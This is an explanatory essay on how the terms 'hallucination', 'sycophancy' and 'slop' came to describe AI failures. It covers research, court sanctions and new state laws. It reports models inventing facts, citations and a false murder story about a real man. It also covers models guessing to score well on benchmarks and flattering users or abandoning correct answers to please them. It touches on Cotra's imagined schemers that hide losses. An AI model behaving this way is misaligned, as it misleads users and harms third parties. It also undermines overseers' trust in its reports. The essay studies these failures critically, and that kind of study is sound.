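The word came into wide use without an agreed meaning. Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024), in *AI Hallucinations*, searched 14 databases for work published between January 2013 and October 2023. They found 333 records that defined AI hallucination or borrowed a definition, but no consistent meaning among them. Even translation researchers variously described hallucinations as "fluent but irrelevant", "fluent but inadequate" and "abnormal and unrelated". Before ChatGPT, hardly anyone outside computer science had defined the term. According to *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), the share of papers on hallucination that define it has fallen steadily since 2021.

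One disagreement is over whether a hallucination is judged against a source or against the facts. Researchers working on language originally used the word for text that was unfaithful to a source the system had been given. Suppose a program summarises an article about Lisbon and adds that Lisbon is the capital of Portugal, which the article doesn't mention. This is a hallucination on the original definition, but not on OpenAI's, because it is true. If the article contains a mistake and the summary repeats it, the mistake is a hallucination only on OpenAI's definition. Two laboratories could therefore report very different hallucination rates for the same summaries.

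Many researchers distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic hallucinations. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give examples of both:

- An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the user's own prompt. Asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, the model DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The answer, 1, is there in the question.
- An extrinsic hallucination contradicts the training data or the outside world. The researchers asked the same model three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

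### Why language models guess

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that these errors have ordinary causes. Some arise when a model first learns from text, and others persist because developers' tests reward guessing.

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. It rarely makes spelling mistakes, because spelling follows patterns. Birthdays don't, so a model cannot work out one person's birthday from everyone else's. Kalai and colleagues estimate how often such facts will go wrong by using an idea of Alan Turing's. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species she has seen only once, the chance that her next sighting will be of a new species is about a fifth. Similarly, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, there must be many more that don't appear at all. A model that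 has learned to state birthdays as readily as people do will invent those. With at least 99% probability, its error rate satisfies

$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here *sr* is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, *E* is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, and *N* is the number of training examples. The last term, *δ*, measures miscalibration, the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the real frequencies, which pretraining tends to make small. For birthdays *E* is 364, so the second term is about half a percentage point, and with a billion examples the third is about the same. If *sr* is 20%, a well-calibrated model will get at least 19% wrong.

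This result doesn't explain the miscounted Ds. Language models process text in chunks, in this case D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than individual letters. DeepSeek's R1, a model that writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly. A better model can fix that sort of error, but reasoning can't supply a birthday that is missing from the data.

A model could still answer "I don't know". Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to reduce hallucinations, but they also compare models on standard tests, most of which give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. On such a test a model should always guess, because a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

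Their remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers and to state the deduction in the instructions. If a model has probability *p* of being right and a wrong answer costs *k* points, the expected score from answering is

$$p - k(1-p)$$

This is above zero only if *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence level *t*, the examiner sets the penalty at *t*/(1 − *t*). The table shows the average score from answering. "I don't know" always scores zero.

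| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 (answer above 50%) | Penalty of 3 (answer above 75%) | Penalty of 9 (answer above 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 | −8.00 |
| 60% | +0.60 | +0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | +0.95 | +0.90 | +0.80 | +0.50 |

OpenAI's own results show how much the scoring matters. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, its o4-mini model got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. A newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer 52%, so it was wrong on more than half the questions it answered. The older model scores higher if only right answers count. If each wrong answer loses a point, the older model scores −51 per hundred questions and the newer model −4.

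These figures fit the theory but don't test it, since the two models differ in many ways besides how readily they decline to answer. OpenAI also concedes that tests do not directly cause hallucinations. Tests can only lead to them if developers train models to score well or use the scores to choose which models to release, and nobody outside a company forces it to do either. The argument does show that hallucinations are avoidable, contrary to what some researchers had claimed, because a model can always decline to answer, much as Tait had recommended 43 years earlier.

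### Objections to the word

Psychiatrists use "hallucination" for a perception without a stimulus, but a language model perceives nothing. United Nations University's *The Concern Around Saying AI ‘Hallucinates’* calls the word a "dangerously misleading metaphor" that presents a technical flaw as something human and makes that flaw harder for the public to understand.

The word's history weakens this objection's point about perception. Grammarphobia found that in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, to "hallucinate" meant to blunder or be mistaken and, briefly, to deceive. The medical sense of "hallucination" dates only from 1646. A chatbot that gives a wrong birthday is hallucinating in the older sense. But few people who use the word now know that sense, so they may still imagine a machine with a mind.

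Østergaard and colleagues raised a different problem in the journal Schizophrenia Bulletin, as Maleki and colleagues report. They argued that naming a machine's failures after a symptom of mental illness stigmatises patients, particularly people with schizophrenia, and could undo some of psychiatry's work against stigma. The people with most reason to object had little say in giving the word its new sense. A review of definitions could not show whether the new sense has actually made stigma worse.

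The writer Naomi Klein accused the industry of choosing a term that lets it admit its products make mistakes while feeding the myth that those products are almost alive. Pearson shares her politics but not her account of the word's origin, since researchers were using it decades before companies sold chatbots. The word does not seem to prevent people from blaming companies. Kalai and colleagues used it in a paper that criticises how the whole industry tests its models, and European campaigners used it in the headline of an article announcing a complaint against OpenAI.

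In what may be the most serious criticism, Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu argued that "hallucination" implies that a chatbot normally reports reality and occasionally errs, when in fact it produces true and false sentences by the same process. Pearson points out that the image researchers' sense of the word avoids this problem. Baker and Kanade described every pixel their program added as hallucinated, whether or not it matched the real face.

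### "Bullshit", "fabrication" and "confabulation"

Bergstrom and Ogbunu proposed calling the output "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech by someone who wants to sound right and, unlike a liar, doesn't care what is true. Gunkel and Coghlan replied that "bullshit" also treats a machine as a person, which is many of its supporters' objection to "hallucination". They consider "hallucinate" and "confabulate" the better metaphors, according to *Hallucinating with AI* (2025), an essay mainly about delusions in chatbot users.

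"Indifferent to truth" also overstates the case. Kalai and colleagues cite research in which a model's internal activity helped to predict whether its answer was accurate, so the model has some relevant information even if its training does not make it use that information. If everything a chatbot writes is bullshit, the word cannot distinguish its false statements from its true ones. A judge who finds an invented case in a brief needs a name for that citation rather than for how the software produces all its text.

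*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* cites a survey in which 40.46% of researchers favoured the plainer term "fabrication". Maleki and colleagues also thought it promising, because it describes invented facts without referring to illness.

"Confabulation" is the clinical term for filling a gap in knowledge or memory with a false story, without meaning to deceive. That describes the invented birthdays well, though not the miscounted Ds. It became an official term in July 2024, when the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) included it in a list of twelve risks from generative AI. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) defines confabulation as confidently stated but false content that may mislead users. The definition also covers answers that depart from the prompt or contradict something the system wrote earlier. One example is a false summary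 of a patient's records that leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis.

NIST's term, "confabulation", has much the same faults as "hallucination". NIST noted a complaint that "hallucination" and "fabrication" attribute human characteristics to machines, but people also confabulate, some because they are ill. "Confabulation" is also less familiar, and NIST had to explain that people commonly call confabulations "hallucinations". NIST's framework is voluntary, so nobody has to use its term, and researchers are already giving "confabulation" other meanings. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* reserves it for errors that a model makes consistently however the user phrases the question, and calls errors that depend on the phrasing "semantic illusions".

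### Invented cases in court

Judges have more experience than any other officials in punishing people for relying on hallucinations. On 22 June 2023, Judge Castel in New York issued a sanctions order in *Mata v. Avianca*, which UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) calls the first high-profile case of a lawyer using hallucinated legal authority in a brief.

Courts could penalise lawyers for hallucinations in their filings without creating a new offence. KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) explains that a long-standing rule makes lawyers responsible for the accuracy of what they file, whatever tool they used. Penalties vary widely. In March 2026 a federal court ordered an Oregon lawyer to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs, possibly a record. Two months later a judge in Louisiana fined a lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course.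 A law clerk had found fabricated quotations in that lawyer's first draft. According to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), the lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reading it. The judge found seven invented or misrepresented quotations.

Damien Charlotin, a French legal researcher, started a database of such cases in April 2025 to find out whether hallucinations were really a problem. Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that it held 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, up from about 1,200 in early April. The pace seems to be slowing. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. He credits better AI models for most of the decline and thinks the total is small, all things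 considered.

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* covers only legal decisions in cases where AI produced invented material, so it will not include a false quotation that neither the other side nor the judge notices. American cases made up 1,116 of the 1,600 he had recorded by June, partly because US court records are easier to search.

Judges have made the same mistake. A federal judge in Mississippi issued a temporary order against the state's restrictions on teaching about diversity. The order cited a nonexistent appeal decision, quoted invented passages of the law and relied on statements from fictitious people. The judge acknowledged that a law clerk had used AI, but called the errors "clerical". Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that in October the appeals court rejected that description, cancelled a later injunction and gave the case to another judge.

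### Inaccurate data and fictitious sources

A lawyer can check a citation before filing it, but a person whom a chatbot defames may never see the conversation. In Europe, noyb, a privacy group founded by the Austrian activist Max Schrems, has used data protection law to try to help such people. It filed its first complaint about hallucinations with the Austrian regulator in April 2024 (Fortune, 2024). ChatGPT had given the wrong date of birth for a public figure, the same kind of fact that Kalai and colleagues later used as their main example. OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date, only block it for certain prompts.

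The second complaint involved much greater harm. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT what it knew about him. It answered that he had murdered two of his children, tried to murder a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The story was false, but it correctly gave the number and sex of his children and the name of his home town. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) quotes Holmen as saying he was most scared that someone could read it and believe it.

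The group noyb used "hallucinations" in its headline, but its legal argument was about accuracy. Article 5(1)(d) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which Norway also applies, requires companies to keep personal data accurate. Calling the story inaccurate data gave Holmen a claim under existing law, including a right to have the data corrected or erased. The word "hallucination" has no such legal force. In noyb's view, OpenAI also cannot avoid its duty by displaying a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes.

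The legal category has not yet brought him a result. ChatGPT stopped repeating the story once OpenAI had it search the web for information about people, but the false data may remain in the model. The Irish regulator has taken over as lead authority, and noyb lists the complaint as pending, with no entry since June 2025. Other attempts to enforce the GDPR against chatbots have also had little success. The title of the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* sums up the record as "One Fine, Zero Survivors". In March 2026 a court in Rome annulled a €15 million fine that Italy had imposed on OpenAI for several violations.

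South Africa's cabinet approved a draft national AI policy in March 2026 and published it for comment on 10 April. The news site News24 then discovered that several of the academic journals the policy cited did not exist. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft on 26 April. SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026) quotes him as saying that the reference list contained "various fictitious sources" and that the failure was "not a mere technical issue". The formal notice of withdrawal followed on 12 June, two days after the comment period was due to end, according to ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026). Malatsi has promised a new draft by March 2027, as Schutters (2026) reports in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*.

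## Sycophancy

A sycophantic chatbot tells users what they want to hear. It may agree with a false statement, praise a bad poem, or tell someone who treated a friend badly that she was right. People often like sycophantic answers, so they may be less likely to complain than a lawyer who is fined over a hallucinated case.

### From flattery to a technical term

In ancient Athens a *sykophantes* was a man who brought malicious prosecutions. English writers borrowed the word in the sixteenth century to mean an informer, and soon afterwards a flatterer.

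Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, applied the word to AI in a September 2021 blog post, *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*. She imagined an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. Some candidates are saints who want to help, some are schemers with their own plans, and some are sycophants who will do whatever pleases the child in the short term. The child cannot tell them apart because they all interview well. Cotra was worried about powerful future systems, and flattery was only a small part of her concern, since a sycophant running the company might also hide its losses.

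In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Ethan Perez and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, measured sycophancy by giving language models invented biographies of users, followed by multiple-choice questions. On questions about philosophy and AI research, the largest models chose the answer that matched the user's views more than 90% of the time.

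Mrinank Sharma and colleagues tested five chatbots for *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). The chatbots often abandoned correct answers when a user merely questioned them. They also reviewed a text more favorably if the user said they liked it.

Sycophancy probably results from the way companies train chatbots. People compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. If people favour agreeable answers even slightly, this training can amplify that preference in the chatbot's answers. Sharma and colleagues examined a large set of such comparisons and found that matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer people chose.

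### "Glazing"

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users were using. Users noticed the change within days, and many called it "glazing", online slang for praising someone excessively. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the model "glazes too much". In one widely shared example, ChatGPT called a plan to sell "shit on a stick" genius and suggested investing $30,000 in it. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

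OpenAI explained in two blog posts that it had started to reward the model for users' thumbs-up ratings, which had weakened another part of the training that limited sycophancy. Trials with a small number of users had gone well. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

Three years and seven months after Cotra's post, OpenAI and the news reports called the problem "sycophancy". Users had noticed the behaviour and named it without help from researchers. Their own word describes gushing praise better than "sycophancy" does, but it doesn't cover a chatbot that quietly accepts a false statement.

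### Sycophancy and politeness

Ordinary politeness excuses some kinds of sycophancy more than others.

Politeness rarely requires anyone to agree with a false statement. A dinner guest may say nothing when her host says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, but if he asks her directly, she can correct him kindly. Agreeing with false statements is the easiest kind of sycophancy to measure, because researchers know the right answer and can count how often a chatbot abandons it.

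Praise for poor work is harder to judge, because people disagree about what is good and a teacher who starts with the best thing in a weak essay is not lying. Sharma and colleagues avoided this difficulty by having chatbots review the same text several times while varying only what the user said about it. A polite reviewer might be gentle with everyone, so the sign of sycophancy is a verdict that changes to suit the user. The harm depends on the stakes, such as whether the user is writing a poem for fun or about to invest $30,000.

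Friends often take each other's side in a quarrel, but a chatbot can sympathize with a user without judging who was right. Saying "That sounds painful" is polite, but telling the user "You did nothing wrong" means judging an absent person after hearing only one side. If the judgment is mistaken, that person may suffer for it without ever seeing the conversation.

### Experiments on quarrels

Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford University studied this last kind of sycophancy in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), later published in *Science*. They asked 11 language models for advice and compared the answers with people's. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis of a chatbot bill. Some requests came from a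 Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers who was in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in about half of the cases where the forum had agreed that the writer was at fault. Strangers on that forum can be blunt, so chatbots may differ less from a friend than from the forum.

The researchers then tested how such answers affect people. In one experiment, about 800 people imagined themselves in a quarrel taken from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their conduct. In another, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to be sycophantic or not.

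| | Imagined quarrel | Real quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right, compared with the non-sycophantic group | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship, compared with the non-sycophantic group | 28% lower | 10% lower |

The published version added a third experiment, bringing the total to more than 2,400 participants. The effect came from the chatbot's endorsement, and making its tone more neutral while keeping that endorsement made no difference.

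The experiments compared two chatbots and had no group without one. Part of the gap may therefore come from the critical chatbot persuading people to apologise, rather than from the sycophantic one talking them out of it. The experiments also measured what people said they were willing to do, not whether they did it.

Participants trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes the study's conclusion that "the very feature that causes harm also drives engagement". Complaints and thumbs-down ratings will also tend to understate the problem, because the people who received the harmful advice were pleased with it.

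### The attorneys general's letter

In November 2025, three former federal officials published a brief with Georgetown Law (2025) that defined AI sycophancy as a chatbot's tendency to be "overly flattering or agreeable", the words OpenAI had used to describe its withdrawn update. The brief proposed that companies recall chatbots whose sycophancy they could not control, make named executives responsible for it, and notify users exposed to it.

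The next month, 42 attorneys general sent a letter about "sycophantic and delusional outputs" to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. Several of its demands, including recall procedures, named executives and independent audits, resembled the Georgetown proposals. The attorneys general also wanted a permanent warning on the screen where users type, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild.

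The letter defined sycophantic outputs as those of a model that "single-mindedly pursues human approval", including by exploiting the people who evaluate it. This closely matches Cotra's description of her imaginary sycophants. The definition suits her purpose better than a prosecutor's, because it concerns what a model has learned to pursue, which nobody can tell from a single compliment. To describe the harm to users, the letter relied on OpenAI's own account of the GPT-4o update, which included "fueling anger" and "urging impulsive action".

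The attorneys general classed these outputs as dark patterns, alongside "anthropomorphization, harmful content generation, and manipulating users to increase retention". Those three are among the categories Kran and colleagues used in DarkBench. Calling sycophancy a dark pattern links a new complaint to a term already in several states' laws.

The letter argued that sycophantic outputs might break existing laws on defective products, failure to warn customers and unfair or deceptive practices. Boston 25 News reports that in October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that its chatbot hurt children and deceived adults.

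### Washington and California avoid the word

Washington State's law on companion chatbots, *ESHB 2225*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires companies to take reasonable measures against techniques that draw a child into an emotional relationship with a chatbot or prolong one. These techniques include "excessive praise designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use", so a compliment alone does not break the rule.

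California came close to putting "sycophantic" into law. An early version of the California Legislature's *SB 1119* required measures against "overly sycophantic responses" to children. By the end of June 2026, the bill defined "sycophantic" as validating a user's preferences or desires with the main purpose or effect of optimising engagement. It would have barred only "excessively" sycophantic answers, meaning those likely to substantially impair the user's autonomy or choices. That test came almost word for word from California's definition of a dark pattern.

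Legislators then removed the word from the list of things a chatbot must not do. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on 10 September. It requires reasonable measures against "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context", according to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). Companies have until 1 July 2027 to comply, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* (2026).

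The final wording is easier for a parent to understand than the June definition, but it covers less. The committee that analysed the bill had cited Cheng's experiments as evidence that sycophancy does harm. In those experiments, a neutrally worded endorsement had the same effect as a warm one. A neutral endorsement contains no excessive praise, but the June definition could have covered it because that definition was about validation.

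### New York bans "flattery or sycophancy"

The New York State Senate's *S. 9051* (2026), as introduced in January, would have barred chatbots from giving minors answers that "prioritize flattery or sycophancy" over the user's safety. It would also have forbidden chatbots to call themselves "I" and allowed injured users to sue. In *S. 9051--A* (2026), legislators made the bill milder by removing the pronoun rule and the right to sue. They kept the word "sycophancy" but removed the reference to safety, so the ban was no longer limited to answers that put flattery ahead of safety.

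Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version, *S. 9051--B* (2026), on 28 October 2026, five years and a month after Cotra's post. From 1 January 2027, a chatbot may not "engage in flattery or sycophancy with the user" if the user is under 18. The law defines 14 terms, but not "flattery" or "sycophancy". The attorney general can issue rules to define them, and can seek up to $25,000 for each violation.

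The ban also affects adults in New York. A company must check by an approved method that a user is an adult before its chatbot can flatter them or offer the other prohibited features.

This may be the first state law to use the word "sycophancy". However, MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counts twelve states that have regulated companion chatbots this year, so one of the others could have used it earlier.

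### The case for the law and the case against

The law's supporters talk mostly about companionship and suicide. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*, the Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, said legislators had to prevent more deaths like that of Adam Raine, a teenager whose family blames ChatGPT for his suicide. The Assembly passed the bill unanimously. Hochul said children would no longer have chatbots that "pretend to be their friends".

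Common Sense Media, a campaign group that helped develop the bill, connects this to flattery. Its *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) argues that chatbots simulate intimacy through "persistent validation" and constant availability, and that children become dependent on them. That is a reason to drop the reference to safety, since a child could become dependent through hundreds of compliments even if none of them were dangerous. But the group's fact sheet described a narrower ban, on putting validation ahead of safety.

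Opponents say companies cannot tell what the law forbids. *New York Bans Artificial Intelligence Features For Children* (Stieber, 2026) reports that Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Meta, warned that companies might cut children off from tutoring tools and homework help. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection, told the Associated Press that it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The Reason Foundation made a similar complaint about Washington's narrower wording in *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended*, calling its standard for excessive praise subjective.

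Tech:NYC also argues that the vague wording may violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Vagueness is a more serious fault in a law about speech because people who are unsure what it forbids will avoid lawful speech too. The clause is also one-sided, since it forbids a chatbot to flatter a child but not to belittle her. New York can reply that protecting children is a strong reason to regulate, and that a chatbot's output may not count as protected speech. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat chatbot output as protected speech at an early stage of a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI.

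### A tutor that says "great question"

Suppose a ten-year-old in Buffalo asks an AI tutor why the sky is blue, and its answer begins with "Great question!" The law applies to almost any generative AI system that holds a conversation, so it covers the tutor unless the tutor is exempt. Chatbots are exempt if they offer only "research or technical assistance" and cannot discuss anything else. A tutor limited to science might qualify, but a general chatbot that helps with homework would not.

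In ordinary English, flattery is excessive or insincere praise. Why the sky is blue is a good question, so the tutor's "great question" is arguably true. But if the tutor begins every answer that way, the praise has nothing to do with the question, and a strict reader could call it flattery. Under the January wording, it would not have mattered whether the compliment was flattery, because it does not put the child's safety at risk.

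The attorney general is unlikely to sue over two friendly words, and a court would probably be reluctant to punish them. But a company's lawyers have to advise on the text, and the safe advice is to remove the praise. Other clauses may cause the tutor more trouble. They bar it from offering "personal opinions", and the state's Business Council, in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, gave the example of an AI tutor saying "I think you did a great job on that answer". They also bar it from implying that it has a professional relationship with the child or is an authority figure, which is hard to avoid if it calls itself her tutor.

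Here is how the clauses on praise, flattery and sycophancy would apply to four replies, assuming that each state's law covers the chatbot:

| Reply to a child | Washington | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Great question!" | Allowed | Allowed | Arguable |
| Calls a weak essay brilliant | Banned only if meant to build attachment or prolong use | Probably banned | Banned |
| Accepts that 7 × 8 is 54 because the child insists | Allowed | Allowed | Banned if "sycophancy" has its technical sense |
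| Says, without any praise, that she was right to lie to her friend | Allowed | Allowed | Banned if "sycophancy" has its technical sense |

Accepting the wrong sum is the worst of these failures for a tutor, and researchers have measured this kind of sycophancy since 2022. Only New York's wording could cover it, and only if the attorney general or a court decides that "sycophancy" means more than flattery. They would have some reason to, because the wording is "flattery or sycophancy" and the second word would otherwise add nothing.

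## Slop and AI psychosis

"Slop" and "AI psychosis" became everyday terms before specialists agreed on what either meant. Slop is poor or unwanted material that people make with AI, usually in bulk. AI psychosis is a popular name for losing touch with reality during long conversations with a chatbot.

### From 4chan to the dictionaries

"Slop" meant dung or slime in the Middle Ages, and later liquid waste, animal feed and anything worthless, such as bad television. On the anonymous forum 4chan it became an insult for lazy, formulaic entertainment. Li and Banks (2026), in *Defective, Amplified, Contested*, searched an archive of the forum and found no use of the insult before February 2010. According to Language Log's *Ask LLOG*, Wiktionary suggests that the slang may be short for "goyslop", an antisemitic word for junk food that dates from 2016, but if Li and Banks are right, "slop" was already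 in use by then.

Internet users seem to have started applying the word "slop" to AI output after popular image generators appeared in 2022, but it is unclear who did so first. By late 2022, the science fiction magazine Clarkesworld was already receiving a flood of machine-written stories, according to Intelligencer's *The Internet’s AI Slop Problem Is Only Going to Get Worse*. The earliest firm date for the AI sense is 27 January 2024, when Rolling Stone called "synthetic information" the "fancy term for AI-generated slop". O'Toole (2024) noted this use in *Word*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list.

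The word spread that spring, as Google was adding AI-written answers to its search results. One X user complained that every search now started with "a wall of LLM [large language model] slop", according to One Man and His Blog's *An unstoppable tide of server-generated slop* (2024). On 6 May another user, @deepfates, wrote that "slop" was becoming the word for unwanted AI content, just as "spam" had become the word for unwanted email.

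Two days later Simon Willison, a software developer who uses language models a great deal, took up the comparison in *Slop is the new name for unwanted AI-generated content* (Willison, 2024). He argued that AI content is slop only if it is "mindlessly generated and thrust upon someone who didn't ask for it". That month he told the Guardian he hoped the name would make people see this as bad behaviour, as "spam" had done for junk email. Some later writers credit him with coining the term, but he told the New York Times that he had been "quite late to the party".

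The New York Times article, reprinted in Malaysia's The Star as *First came 'spam'. Now, with AI, we've got 'slop'* (2024), asked whether the word would last. It quoted the linguist Adam Aleksic, who had never heard "slop" in this sense until the reporter emailed him. Aleksic later wrote in *the linguistic observer effect* that the article had almost certainly made the word popular, since the Washington Post and Business Insider were using it within two weeks. He may be overstating the article's effect, because the Guardian had already covered the word in May and Google's new search results had just given millions of people something to apply it to.

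Oxford shortlisted "slop" for its 2024 word of the year, but it lost to "brain rot". Cambridge Dictionary added the AI sense in June 2025. Macquarie, an Australian dictionary, chose "AI slop" as its word of 2025, and The Economist and Merriam-Webster then chose "slop". In January 2026 the American Dialect Society did the same. *2025 Word of the Year is "slop"* (Zimmer, 2026) points out that the society had nominated "AI slop" a year earlier, and that people no longer needed to add "AI".

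### Does "slop" name a harm?

What counts as slop depends on whose definition one uses. The New Daily's *Macquarie’s word of the year is a load of slop* (2025) and Fortune's *The word of the year is slop, Merriam-Webster says* (2025) report two dictionary definitions, which differ on whether the material has to be unrequested.

| Definition | Must AI have made it? | Must it be poor? | Must it be unwelcome? |
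|---|---|---|---|
| Willison, May 2024 | Yes | No, but nobody took care over it | Yes, the recipient did not ask for it |
| Oxford, November 2024 | Yes | Poor, inauthentic or inaccurate | People share it indiscriminately or intrusively |
| Cambridge, June 2025 | Usually | Yes | No |
| Macquarie, November 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes, the user did not request it |
| Merriam-Webster, December 2025 | Yes | Yes | No, but there is usually a lot of it |

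Willison's definition of slop describes a way of treating other people, while Merriam-Webster's and Cambridge's describe a product. If a man asks a chatbot for a dozen birthday poems and enjoys them although they are bad, the poems are arguably slop under Merriam-Webster's definition but not under Willison's. A fluent, accurate report that someone generates and sends to forty colleagues without reading it would be slop only under Willison's.

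Ordinary users mostly complain about the content itself. Li and Banks analysed 516 posts and comments containing the phrase "AI slop", written in six Reddit forums between January 2023 and October 2025. They counted 108 remarks about visual faults, such as merged bodies or a sign reading "expror" instead of "exit", and 92 about cruelty and other moral offences, such as a video of kittens in a blender. Only 25 remarks were about wider dangers, such as lost jobs or harm to children and the elderly. Another 68 expressed enjoyment. One of the forums was devoted to AI's failures, which probably inflated the count of visual faults.

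Some of the posts did describe serious harm. One person's parents had stopped prescribed medical treatment after watching AI-generated advertisements, and had also fallen for several scams. But we already have names for these harms, "misinformation" and "fraud". Calling the advertisements slop adds that they were cheap to make, which explains why there were so many but not what was wrong with them.

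"Slop" is a mass noun, like "litter", which makes it more useful for harms that come from quantity. One picture of a cat takes up two seconds of a viewer's time, but millions of them can make a search engine useless or bury the work of professional artists. Spotify removed 75 million "spammy" AI-generated tracks after complaints from artists and listeners, according to Li and Banks. Each track may have done little harm, so a musician who lost listeners could hardly have identified which one was to blame.

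Kommers, Duede and colleagues (2026), in *Why Slop Matters*, object that the word condemns the material before anyone has examined it. They argue that slop meets a real demand, because people want content so specialised that no human would find it worth making. They compare slop with kitsch, which the critic Clement Greenberg attacked in 1939. One of his targets, Norman Rockwell, now has his own museum. Kommers and colleagues list three typical features of slop: it looks competent but lacks substance, it takes far less effort to make than it would without AI, and people can mass-produce it.

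This is a fair reply to people who reject everything made with AI. Li and Banks found 35 remarks of roughly that kind, including some about an image whose message the posters liked. This reply does less to answer Willison, because a picture can have aesthetic value and still be a nuisance to someone who didn't want it. A video about a poor ginger cat whose partner leaves him for a rich white one has had 186.5 million views, and presumably some of those viewers enjoyed it. Other people, posting in the forums Li and Banks studied, said they had clicked "not interested" hundreds of times and still got slop in their feeds.

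People also find it hard to agree on quality. Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* that people differ over whether a given text is slop. They note that readers can perceive a text as slop even when a human wrote it.

### Workslop

"Workslop" is AI-generated work that looks finished but has little in it, and it has a more obvious victim, the colleague who has to use it. Niederhoffer and colleagues used the word in the title of a 2025 Harvard Business Review article, *AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity*. Merriam-Webster's word-of-the-year statement, quoted in FOX 10 Phoenix's *Here's what Merriam-Webster named its word of the year for 2025*, mentions workslop reports "that waste coworkers' time". For example, an employee saves an hour by having a chatbot write a report, and a colleague then spends at least that long working out what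 it means and whether it is true.

People sent each other empty reports long before chatbots, but readers could recognize a badly written one, and a long one at least showed that somebody had spent time on it. The new word conveys that neither clue works any more. The Harvard Business Review's claim about productivity is harder to establish. Workers in a survey can estimate how much time they lose to a colleague's report, but they can't tell whether the company as a whole produces less, since the same tools may save time elsewhere.

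"Workslop" is one of many words built on "slop". Making Science Public's *From sloppers to slopocalypse* (2026) collects dozens of others, including "slopper" for a person who asks a chatbot about everything and "Microslop" for Microsoft. Users and critics invented most of these words, and many are jokes or insults. The blog contrasts them with terms such as "carbon footprint", which mostly came from companies, governments and campaign groups.

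### Slopaganda

Oxford University Press chose "slopaganda" as its Word of the Year for 2026, defining it as low-quality propaganda that people produce with generative AI and distribute widely online (*Slopaganda is the Oxford Word of the Year 2026*, 2026). The word dates from the 1920s, when "slop" could mean any unappetising mush and "slopaganda" meant something badly made or thoughtless.

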